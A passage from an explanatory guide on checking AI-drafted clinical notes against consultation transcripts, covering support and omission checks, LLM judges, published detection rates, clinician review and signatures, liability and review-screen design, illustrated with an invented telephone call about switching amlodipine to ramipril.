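> **Plan:** Stop amlodipine. Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day. Kidney blood test in two weeks.

It takes about ten seconds to read. The three flags, for the allergy answer, the change of drug and the empty Assessment, would take about another 30 seconds.

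Amlodipine can cause swollen ankles, and the clinician stops it in the same call, so the swelling may be the reason. Augnito's permissive judge would probably accept that inference. But a reading of 152/94 is also high for someone already taking amlodipine, so the clinician may have stopped it because it wasn't working well enough, or for both reasons.

If the draft attributed the ankle swelling to amlodipine and the clinician signed it, another doctor might add the drug to the patient's list of adverse reactions and avoid prescribing it for years. More seriously, a doctor who sees the patient a month later might consider the swelling explained and not look for heart failure or kidney disease, which can also cause it. A clinician who does suspect amlodipine can briefly add that to the Assessment.

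The kidney blood test poses a smaller risk of the same mistake. The draft should list the test without a reason, because the clinician didn't give one. Doctors routinely order this test after starting a patient on ramipril, but it could also be meant to find the cause of the swelling.

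## Check the draft against the transcript in both directions

An agent that drafts the invented call correctly one day may produce this the next:

> **Subjective:** Puffy ankles "since last week". Home blood pressure 152/94, read out by patient. No known drug allergies.
> **Objective:** Telephone call. Mild pitting oedema.
> **Assessment:** None stated.
> **Plan:** Stop amlodipine. Start ramipril 25 mg once a day.

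This draft has four errors. Three are in what it says: an allergy answer that nobody heard, a physical finding from a telephone call, and ten times the right dose of ramipril. The fourth is that it leaves out the kidney blood test. Software that only checks the draft's claims will miss this error, because the draft doesn't mention the test. To find it, the software has to go through the transcript and check that each fact appears in the draft. An agent therefore needs a support check, which runs from the note to the transcript, and an omission check, which runs from the transcript to the note.

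### The support check

1. Split the draft into claims that each state one thing. "Start ramipril 25 mg once a day" becomes a drug, a dose and a frequency.
2. For each claim, collect the transcript lines that the draft cites, the lines around them and any later lines on the same subject. Without the later lines, the check would miss corrections.
3. Run plain software rules on numbers, doses, drug names, sides of the body and examination findings.
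4. Give the claim and its lines to an LLM judge, which must choose one of three labels: supported, contradicted or not addressed.
5. Make the judge copy out the words it relied on, and have ordinary code confirm that they occur in the transcript.
6. Flag every claim that breaks a rule, lacks a genuine quotation or gets a label other than "supported", and show the clinician the relevant lines.

Liu and colleagues used the same three labels to compare claims with a clinician's own summary, and a clinic could adapt their instructions for step 4. The judge must not use medical knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible. If the source doesn't mention the claim, the label is "not addressed". "No known drug allergies" therefore gets that label when the transcript doesn't mention allergies, however common that answer is among patients. Certainty is part of the claim, so a note contradicts the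 source if it turns a possibility into a definite finding or hedges something the source states outright.

### Rules that need no language model

| Item | Rule | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Every number in the draft must occur in the transcript, once software has turned number words into digits | A temperature of 13.7 when the patient said 37 |
| Doses | The drug, amount and unit must come from the same instruction | Ramipril 25 mg |
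| Drug names | Every drug must match a name in the transcript, directly or through a list of brand names | Cetirizine when the clinician said Cetraben |
| Left and right | The side must match the one a speaker gave for that body part | "Left knee" when the patient said the right |
| Telephone calls | No physical finding may have the status "observed" | "Mild pitting oedema" |

These rules take very little compute and give the same result every time, so they should run before the LLM judge. They need some care, though. Line 8 of the invented call begins with "Right", which a simple word search would mistake for a side of the body. If a clinician tells a patient to take two 500 mg tablets, the note may reasonably give the dose as "1 g", so the dose rule has to do some arithmetic. The telephone rule should let through anything the patient measured or described, with the status "reported". It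 doesn't suit video calls, where a clinician can see a rash.

The rules also can't account for the context of the conversation, so the drug-name rule would still pass indapamide and the husband's warfarin. The LLM judge is there to check the draft against that context.

### How reliable are judgements of support?

VeriFact, a research system, works much like the support check, but it compares text with a patient's medical record instead of a transcript. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) describe the data they used to test it. They took summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some by clinicians and some by an LLM, and split them into 13,070 statements. At least three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the rest of the record. A majority vote decided the correct label, with further review when all three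 disagreed.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority vote on 93.2% of statements, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. The best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This doesn't quite make the software more reliable than a clinician, because a majority vote smooths out individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than another clinician.

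The average also hides lower agreement on the labels that matter most for a guardrail. An earlier version of the study, *VeriFact* (2025), reports that clinicians agreed 65.8% to 88.7% of the time when a statement was supported, but only 30.8% to 50.7% of the time on the other two labels. If most statements are supported, a checker can score well overall and still be poor at spotting the few that aren't. A buyer should ask for separate results on unsupported claims.

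Even a genuine quotation may not fully support a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well LLMs back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Depending on the model, the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims. When quotes fell short, they usually gave partial support, such as mentioning the drug but not the dose, and rarely gave none. Step 5 therefore only proves that the quoted words are in the transcript, and a person or another check still has to judge whether they fully support the claim.

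### The omission check

1. Have an LLM list the clinically important facts in the transcript, each with a supporting quotation. It must not see the draft.
2. Have a second model remove facts that are unsupported, repeated or too trivial for a note, and grade the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. Give a third model the draft and the numbered list. For each fact, it must answer "present" or "absent".
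4. If any critical fact is absent, flag the note and show the clinician the fact and its quotation.

For the invented call, the list should contain the swelling, the home blood pressure, the two changes of medicine, the blood test and the unanswered allergy question. When the third model checks the faulty draft against this list, it should mark the blood test as absent, and also the unanswered question, because the draft gives an answer instead.

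This procedure comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion study to Fox and colleagues' census, and some of its details are worth copying. Code compares the prompts for steps 1 and 2 with samples of the note's text and stops the run if any of the note has leaked in. The prompt for step 3 leaves out the grades, because they might make the model search more thoroughly for critical facts. Each answer must include its fact's number so that the software can detect if the model skips one.

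The study also tested a second check of facts the model had marked absent from the note. This check found 79 of the 299 facts in the note, but it made no measurable difference to how many faulty notes the pipeline caught, so a clinic could leave it out.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

The simpler approach is to give an LLM the transcript and the draft and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. To test it, Fox and colleagues needed notes with known omissions. Researchers often treat a clinician's note as correct and score the software's note against it, so the team first checked 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts of the mock consultations they described, all from two public collections.

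Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change a reader's understanding or the patient's care. The UK notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the US notes 7.1, and missing facts were the most common kind. In one case the clinician thought the patient had "a little contusion", and the note recorded it as a definite diagnosis. An LLM did this audit under strict instructions, and the UK notes were brief by design, so the figures may be too high. But an evaluation that uses such notes as its answer key will penalise software for correctly recording what the notes omit or get wrong.

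The researchers instead built fact lists from the transcripts and used them to repair the notes. They made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one planted error. They used 495 pairs for the main test, 293 with an omission and 202 with something added or altered.

The eight judge designs came from three choices. The judge checked either support alone or support and completeness, it gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the software asked it either once or eight times. All eight used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean twin:

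Discrimination = (W + T/2) / N

W is the number of pairs the judge put in the right order, T is the number of ties, and N is the number of pairs. A judge that guesses gets a score of 0.5.

| Planted error | Range across the eight designs |
|---|---|
| Something added or altered | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Something omitted | 0.50 to 0.63 |

Even the best design for omissions put only 43% of those pairs in the right order and tied on another 41%.

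A clinic can't make this comparison because it has only one version of each note, with no copy known to be free of omissions. When checking single notes, two of the eight designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of notes without one. The other six flagged both kinds about equally often.

### Why absence is hard to see

The judge can search the transcript for "mild pitting oedema" because the draft contains those words, but the missing blood test leaves it no words to look up. Fox and colleagues point to AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, in which LLMs caught most inserted text but did far worse on deletions. They improved when researchers put a marker in each gap. That can't be done for real notes, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing.

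Better instructions made little difference. An existing judge's prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. An optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, produced longer, sensible instructions, but their gains disappeared on new consultations.

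The gap also remained with a different model. Two of the designs, run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 0.95 on added or altered content but 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions.

People may not share this weakness. In another study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of each, which is too few to leave this check to the clinician.

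### What listing the facts achieves

Both methods that worked list the transcript's facts before looking for them in the note. The pipeline does this in separate steps, as in the algorithm above. The other method is a single LLM call with a prompt to list the important facts and then compare the transcript and note in both directions. The optimiser wrote this prompt, but it became useful only when the researchers turned on the model's reasoning.

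| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the clinician gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | About $0.14 |

The single call's price is for three runs at 4.6 cents each, because the detection figures come from a majority vote of three.

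The list accounts for only about a third of the pipeline's advantage. On a smaller set of pairs, adding the list to the ordinary judge's prompt while still asking for one overall score raised its discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79.

The way the software combines those answers also affects how many omissions it catches. A typical list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the share present in the note by less than three percentage points, and a threshold on that share will rarely flag the note. On the smaller set, such a threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. The rule in step 4, applied to the same answers, caught 20.6%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

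The pipeline can't replace the support check, because a made-up finding doesn't change the share of facts present in the note. Measured by that share, the pipeline scored 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. The single call scored 0.98, so it could help with both checks.

The pipeline's results call for caution because the researchers designed it themselves and it resembles the method they used to create the test, which may have helped it. In its favour, a physician (though also an author) reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten without knowing which verdict came from which.

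### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared more than once, so the researchers also tested what happens when the main statement of a fact is missing but another mention remains. For example, a note might have nothing under its Allergies heading while its Plan says "doxycycline chosen because of penicillin allergy".

Both methods failed on these 57 notes. The pipeline flagged none, and the single call flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate alone would produce.

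This can still count as an omission, even though a careful reader would find the allergy. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where software that reads only the allergy list would miss it.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. If the draft already exists as structured statements, ordinary code can do part of the work. It can confirm that the Allergies heading has an entry, that every new medicine has a dose or a "dose not stated" mark, and that every test the clinician requested appears under Plan. These checks won't help with facts that have no fixed place in the note, such as a worry the patient mentioned in passing.

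### What happens to 1,000 notes

In the census of commercial products, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. At that rate, 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission and 846 would not. The number of flags is then:

Flags = (154 × detection rate) + (846 × false-alarm rate)

| | Single call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, flagged | 57 | 38 |
| Omission, missed | 97 | 116 |
| No omission, flagged | 52 | 23 |
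| No omission, not flagged | 794 | 823 |

Both the single call and the pipeline miss most omissions. The chance that a note has an omission is 15.4% before checking, and if the note isn't flagged, it falls to 10.9% with the single call and 12.4% with the pipeline. That is a small improvement, so the software shouldn't put a green tick or the word "complete" on notes that pass.

The two methods' flags also take different amounts of time to check. A pipeline flag might read "kidney blood test in two weeks: not in note", which a clinician can settle in about ten seconds. With one fact per flag, the pipeline's 61 flags would take about ten minutes. A score of 8 out of 10 doesn't identify the problem, so the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript. If that takes three minutes, the single call's 109 flags would take nearly five and a half hours, or about 20 seconds for each of the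 1,000 notes. That is a large part of the 48 seconds per note that the average clinician might save. The prompt does ask the model to list what is missing, and a clinic could show clinicians that list, but it would first need to test whether the list is right.

### The same checks on real products' notes

The detection rates in that calculation come from notes with a single planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial products in their census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error.

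| Method and setting | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single call, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

At its original threshold, the single call would flag about 505 of the 1,000 notes, 374 of which have no verified omission. Commercial notes are less complete throughout than the repaired ones, so the checks flagged more in them. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the planted set. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict census panel had rejected.

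The single call became usable again after the researchers chose a new threshold on the commercial notes, though it caught fewer omissions than on the planted set. They didn't reset the pipeline's rule, so nobody yet knows whether it can keep false alarms low on such notes. The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them the flag matched the fact the census panel had found, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

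A clinic therefore has to set the threshold on its own notes, and set it again when the product changes. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to do this for unsupported sentences. The clinic takes a sample of *n* notes whose errors it already knows and decides what share of notes, *α*, it will accept with an unsupported sentence that the check fails to flag. It then picks the setting with the fewest flags for which:

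(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here *k* is the number of sample notes in which the check missed at least one unsupported sentence. With 99 notes and a limit of 15%, *k* can be at most 14. The guarantee holds only on average and only for notes like those in the sample, so a threshold set on routine visits may not work for psychiatry or interpreted consultations.

Catching more errors with this method gives the clinician more to review. On mock clinic visits, with a 15% limit, the method caught 87.5% of unsupported sentences by flagging 3.7 sentences per note. A related method caught 88.7% of omissions, but the clinician had to review 15.2 sentences from each transcript. Checking all of these, about 19 sentences, would take more than three minutes at ten seconds each. Few clinicians would have time to do this for every note, but it may be reasonable for a discharge summary or a long medication review.

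### Flag, rewrite or block

Once a check finds a problem, the software can respond in three ways:

| Response | What happens to "ramipril 25 mg" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The clinician sees it beside line 8 and corrects it | The clinician ignores the flag |
| Rewrite | Software changes it before the clinician sees the draft | The new text is also wrong, and nobody knows it changed |
| Block | Software withholds the whole draft | The clinician loses the correct parts too |

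Blocking a whole draft can waste usable text. Bedi and colleagues compared blocking whole summaries with flagging individual sentences at the same level of risk. Blocking rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many with no unsupported content, while flagging marked 8% to 24% of the sentences and left the rest usable.

Three clinicians also carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with flags from the software. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, either the clinician or the software found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But that figure includes omissions the software flagged even if the clinician did nothing about them. In an automated comparison, the edited summaries had improved by similar amounts with and without flags. The reviews also took over 11 minutes each, far longer than a clinician has for an ordinary note. Flags can draw a clinician's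 attention to an omission, but there is little evidence yet that they improve the final note.

Rewriting is attractive because it takes none of the clinician's time. Abridge's white paper describes a checker that does this. One model, trained on more than 50,000 examples, looks for unsupported claims in the first draft and explains its reasoning. Another system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the finding as a false alarm, before the clinician sees the note. Abridge says the checker caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model.

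The white paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the 97% is hard to interpret, because a checker that flagged every sentence would catch 100%. If the software rewrites text, a false alarm can also lead it to delete something true. The white paper doesn't describe a check for omissions.

Adding missing facts automatically is riskier than correcting claims already in the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* tests a system that lists the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those missing from the draft and tells an LLM to insert them. The revised notes contained more of what clinicians had recorded, by up to 7.1 percentage points. But across three models, the system added 4,703 claims to notes on 45 rehabilitation sessions, and an LLM judge found support in the transcript for only 75.0% of them, though it may have missed some evidence. Even so, each note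 gained an average of 22 to 50 claims, depending on the model, while covering only about one more of the claims the therapist had recorded.

Some systems check and rewrite repeatedly. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one for medical questions that splits an answer into facts, checks each, rewrites the wrong ones and checks again, up to three times. The limit is sensible, but the loop ends early if the checker finds no more errors. At that point the new wording may be right, or the checker may have missed an error.

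For clinical notes, software should flag problems by default. It can safely remove a line that breaks a simple rule, such as a finding of "mild pitting oedema" after a telephone call, provided it shows the clinician what it removed. It shouldn't insert a fact without the clinician's approval. Blocking is best kept for actions and for drafts without a sound basis. If the dose in a prepared order for ramipril doesn't match the transcript, the software can hold the order and leave the note open for correction. If most of the recording is inaudible, it shouldn't offer a draft at all.

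### A checker with the same blind spots

If the drafting model misreads the correction in line 8, it may well make the same mistake when judging the draft and approve it. Asking it to judge the draft several times mostly produces the same answer.

A judge from a different developer is more likely to disagree. When Fox and colleagues had models from two developers verify the planted omissions, the models disagreed on at least one question in 57 of 277 pairs, often about whether a trace of the fact remained. Those disagreements showed which pairs needed rechecking.

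The same problem can affect the threshold. Bedi and colleagues used one OpenAI model to label the errors in their sample and a smaller one from the same family as the judge. To test the effect of shared mistakes, they altered the labels so that the labelling model appeared to miss the same errors as the judge. The share of documents with an unflagged error rose above the 15% limit on all three collections they describe, reaching 27% on one. Labels from clinicians avoid this but take longer to collect.

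Comparing the draft with the transcript can't catch a dose that is already wrong in the transcript, even if a different model does the comparing. Catching that error requires outside information, such as the audio or a list of usual doses that flags 25 mg for the clinician to recheck.

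## Have the clinician review, correct and sign

If the transcript contains a wrong dose and automatic checks miss it, only the clinician can keep it out of the record. Clinicians are well placed to catch the error because they were at the visit and know what they meant to prescribe. But when researchers have given clinicians AI drafts with serious errors, most of the clinicians missed them. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a note is correct, though it does establish who is responsible for it.

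### What a signature means

US federal rules require hospitals to have the person responsible for a service authenticate each entry about it with a signature or an electronic equivalent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme, explains the rule to hospital inspectors in *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). Under this guidance, the hospital must require each author to take a specific action to verify that they are responsible for the entry and that it is accurate.

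CMS rules out two shortcuts that a documentation agent could easily offer. Clinicians may not authenticate an entry they can't review, such as one that hasn't been transcribed yet. Software also may not treat a draft as approved because the clinician didn't reject it by a deadline. The guidance is old, but CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) doesn't list this passage among its changes.

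Under Medicare's payment rules, the treating clinician's signature affirms that a note adequately documents the care, and a human scribe doesn't have to sign it (CMS, *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements*, 2024). LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that records transcribed by AI or dictation software also need the clinician's signature.

If a signature is missing or illegible, the clinician can submit a separate attestation. CMS offers optional wording in which the clinician attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge". Calling an AI draft "complete" is a strong claim, because these drafts often have omissions.

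NHS England holds users accountable for the accuracy of whatever they add to the record. They must check the agent's notes every time, soon enough after the visit for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before filing. If the agent has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

NHS England suggests ending the document with a line stating that an ambient scribe helped write it and that the responsible professional has reviewed it. Software should add this line only when the clinician signs. A template that puts it on every draft would record a review before anyone had done it, much like the automatic consent statements alleged in the Sharp lawsuit.

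### Who answers for an error

Suppose the clinician signs a note that wrongly lists ramipril 25 mg, another doctor relies on it, and the patient collapses from low blood pressure. The clinician's professional responsibility is the clearest part of the question of who is accountable. Australia's national commission on healthcare safety agrees with NHS England on this. Its guidance, quoted in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), states that responsibility for the accuracy of scribe output in the record "remains with the clinician".

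The clinician's employer may have to pay a claim. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may still be liable, particularly where they owe the patient a non-delegable duty of care, which an organisation keeps even when somebody else does the work. Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports that in 2025 NHS England described liability for these products as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody can establish which party is liable, a negligence claim may fall on the hospital trust or GP practice. SSLMCs, a group of committees representing English GPs, tells practices that the practice or the individual will be liable for unsafe deployment.

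How much the supplier pays may depend largely on its contract, which NHS England says should set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability. A clinic should look for a clause that ends the supplier's responsibility once the clinician signs. That clause would apply even to errors that no clinician could reasonably have found, such as a fault that drops a line from every note.

Employers also have to make review possible. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* tells organisations to ensure that users check outputs thoroughly, through policies, training and, where needed, audits. If an employer schedules appointments so tightly that clinicians have no time for these checks, it is partly responsible for hurried reviews.

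### How many errors reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues, who audited two commercial scribes, also tested how well physicians catch errors in AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
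- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as having a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five caught the error involving a child's ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

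One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, says this bias is worse under time pressure or a heavy workload. People also monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, so a better agent may get a less careful review. Bala argues that a scribe wrong half the time would keep clinicians alert.

That doesn't make a worse agent safer. The number of errors that reach the record depends on both the draft and the review:

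Signed errors = errors in drafts × share that the reviewer misses

Suppose one agent makes 20 serious errors in 100 notes and its wary users miss half of them, so ten remain in the signed notes. If a better agent makes five and its trusting users miss two thirds, three or four remain. The record is still more accurate with the better agent, but the difference is smaller than it was in the drafts.

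Biro and colleagues tested physicians on messages, so their miss rate may not apply to visit notes. The physicians had no conversation to remember, and catching some of the errors required medical knowledge rather than comparing the text with what someone had said. Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations can check them against what they remember, but this advantage may not last. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who use a scribe may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes.

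### The NYU Langone study

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM and physician drafts summarizing what happened during 100 admissions to NYU Langone, a New York health system. The LLM worked from the written record, not from speech, but editing the drafts resembles reviewing a visit note.

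Ten resident physicians studied each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each draft, without being told who had written it. Eight senior physicians later compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin.

| | LLM draft | Physician draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Average length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
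| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |

The edited LLM summaries were more complete but were rated slightly worse for invented or erroneous content. In 200 comparisons of such content, the senior physicians saw no difference in 129, preferred the physician's summary in 52 (only slightly in 43 of those) and preferred the LLM's in 19. These are comparative ratings rather than counts of errors, and Small and colleagues didn't assess whether the errors could have harmed anyone.

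Automation bias is only one possible explanation. The residents didn't know which drafts came from a machine, although they may have recognised some, and polished writing can seem trustworthy whoever produced it. The tool also relied on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which couldn't take in a whole record at once. It therefore made summaries of summaries, and these often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so the study can't show how many errors the residents removed.

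### What other studies add

Review can remove many errors when people have time for it. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They also report that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, several times the time an agent typically saves per note.

Editing can also make a note less complete. In a Korean emergency department study reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six physicians wrote notes on 50 cases with and without an LLM's help. On a five-point scale, the assisted notes scored higher for correctness than the unassisted ones (4.38 versus 4.20). But they scored lower for completeness than the LLM's unedited drafts (4.23 versus 4.34), so the physicians had probably cut some useful details. Software should therefore repeat the omission check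 after the clinician finishes editing.

A newer pilot at Stanford looks more reassuring. For ten weeks, 11 hospital physicians received drafts from a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts, and the researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal, as epocrates reports. However, the safety results came from the physicians' own reports, which can't include errors they missed.

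### Why edits do not measure reading

Clinics can easily calculate how much of each draft clinicians change, so it is tempting to use that figure to judge how carefully they review. Small and colleagues measured it this way:

Share edited = fewest character changes needed / length of the longer version

The faulty draft of the invented call is about 245 characters long. Changing ramipril from 25 mg to 2.5 mg corrects a tenfold overdose by adding one character, so the share edited is 0.4%. Replacing "puffy" with "swollen" makes no difference to the patient's care, but it takes seven character changes, or about 3%. By this measure, it is seven times as much work as correcting the dose.

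Real edits also mix factual corrections with changes to style and structure. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names, doses and test details, as well as turning paragraphs into lists, moving text between headings and deleting repetition. A clinician may restyle a whole note and still miss a wrong dose.

An unedited note is also ambiguous, because the clinician may have read a good draft carefully or not read it at all. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians left nearly 15% of drafts unchanged, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of those drafts they read. Bala suggests watching for physicians who stop editing altogether. It is sensible to check a sample of their notes, but a target for edits would only encourage people to make trivial wording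 changes. Time spent on the screen is also an unreliable measure of review, because a note can stay open while the clinician answers the phone.

### Build the screen for checking

The review screen should put allergies, medicines and doses, diagnoses and the rest of the plan first, with the full note underneath. This helps a tired reviewer find the few words that could harm a patient if they are wrong. Showing the note from top to bottom, with a sign button at the end, suits a later reader but doesn't help the reviewer find those words.

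Each of these items needs its evidence beside it. After the NYU Langone study, the health system linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Links make checking faster, but a clinician who trusts the draft has little reason to click them, so the screen should show the transcript lines for high-risk items without a click. If the clinic still has the audio, a play button can start it at the matching point.

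The screen should leave unknown answers blank and, before signing, require the clinician to fill in each blank or mark it "still unknown". If the software doesn't allow signing until the allergy field has an answer, somebody will eventually type "none" to get to the next patient.

The agent presents its inferences only as questions, and it should limit even harmless ones. Asking "By mouth?" about every tablet would waste time and teach clinicians to click without reading, so it is better to leave the route to the prescribing software.

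The clinician should sign each note with a separate, deliberate action. A "sign all" button would let a clinician approve 20 notes after opening one, and a timer that signs old drafts would break CMS's rule for hospitals. Unsigned notes should stay clearly marked as drafts, and the system should remind the clinician and then a manager. The best time to review a note is before seeing the next patient.

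### Ask for the clinician's view before showing the draft

Clinicians may rely less on a draft if they commit to their own view before seeing it. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) describes a trial in which Yale medical students wrote a full note on a simulated patient. 47 of them then received an AI note on the same visit and could use it to revise their own. The revisions changed note quality very little, and more than half of the students said the AI note left out important details.

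The opening statement of the patient's problem was the exception. In that section, only eight of the 47 AI notes included how long the symptoms had lasted. After the students revised their notes, the number with a fully acceptable opening fell from 21 to 16. The change was of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that an AI draft can lead people to drop a detail they had already written down.

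A clinician could type a one-line assessment before the draft appears. This takes a few seconds and supplies the part of the note that the agent must not invent. Writing a full note first would defeat the purpose of a documentation agent.

If the clinician enters the ramipril prescription in the record system, software can also compare its dose with the one in the draft. This would catch the wrong "25 mg" even when the speech recogniser made the mistake, because the prescription doesn't depend on the transcript. If the agent prepared the prescription from the same transcript, both would contain the same wrong dose, so the clinician should type the dose before seeing the agent's version.

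### The screen for the invented call

This is how the correct draft of the telephone call could appear, assuming that the clinician skipped the one-line assessment:

| Item | Draft | Evidence shown | Clinician's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Asked, answer not heard | Line 5: "Are you allergic to any medicines?" Line 6: inaudible | Enter the answer, or "still unknown" and set a reminder |
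| Change of medicine | Stop amlodipine. Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day | Line 8, including "start indapamide, no, sorry" | Confirm or change each medicine |
| Assessment | Blank | No assessment stated | Enter one, or leave blank |
| Test | Kidney blood test in two weeks | Line 9 | Change if wrong |
| Rest of the note | Puffy ankles "since last week"; home blood pressure 152/94; telephone call | Lines 2 to 4 and the appointment type | Change if wrong |

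The sign button stays locked until the clinician has dealt with the first three rows. The clinician has to read the last two but doesn't need to click anything, because the recording was clear and nobody changed their mind. Indapamide and the husband's warfarin aren't in the note, but the clinician can see indapamide in the evidence for the change of medicine and the warfarin in the full transcript.

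The allergy row matters most, because the clinician is starting a new medicine without having heard the answer. Suppose they phone the patient back, learn about a penicillin allergy, and then complete the note. The software keeps the original draft and logs what happened:

| Time | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Agent | Created the draft from lines 1 to 9 |
| 10:11 | Clinician | Replaced "asked, answer not heard" with "penicillin: rash"; source, second call to patient |
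| 10:11 | Clinician | Confirmed both changes of medicine |
| 10:12 | Clinician | Added "Ankle swelling, possibly due to amlodipine" |
| 10:12 | Clinician | Signed the note |

This log lets the clinic separate the agent's errors from the clinician's. It also gives the signature its own date and time, which CMS requires in hospitals. Clinicians should know that the log exists, because it could be used against them after a serious error, for example if it shows that they signed a long note four seconds after opening it.

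### One tick or several decisions

Asking the clinician for a separate decision on each high-risk item takes longer, but it leaves better evidence of review than a single box next to the sign button labeled "I have reviewed this note and confirm that it is accurate."

| | One tick | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's task | Confirm the whole note | Enter, confirm or change each high-risk item |
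| Evidence in the log | Who took responsibility, and when | The same, plus an answer for each item |
| What remains unknown | Whether they read the note | Whether they thought about each answer |
| Likely time for the invented call, after reading | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |

Ticking a box establishes responsibility, but a signature already does that. A tick is a weak check on accuracy because the clinician ticks the box in the same way whether the note is right or wrong. Requiring the clinician to type the patient's allergies at least interrupts that routine.

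Separate decisions can become routine too. With three items in each of 20 notes, a clinician makes 60 decisions a day. If "confirm" is the right answer to 57 of them, the clinician will soon learn to press it before reading the item, or without reading it at all. Requiring confirmation of every sentence would make this worse, since almost all would be correct. Small and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether attestation steps and warnings about AI errors improve documentation.

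Current evidence gives a clinic better reason to ask clinicians for a few separate decisions than to have them tick a box, as long as it treats this as an experiment. The software should ask only about unclear or high-risk items, and it shouldn't select "confirm" in advance. Where possible, it should ask the clinician to enter the fact, because typing "2.5" takes more thought than agreeing with "25". If clinicians still answer faster than anyone could read, the clinic should cut the number of questions before it adds another warning.

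### Correct the copies as well as the note

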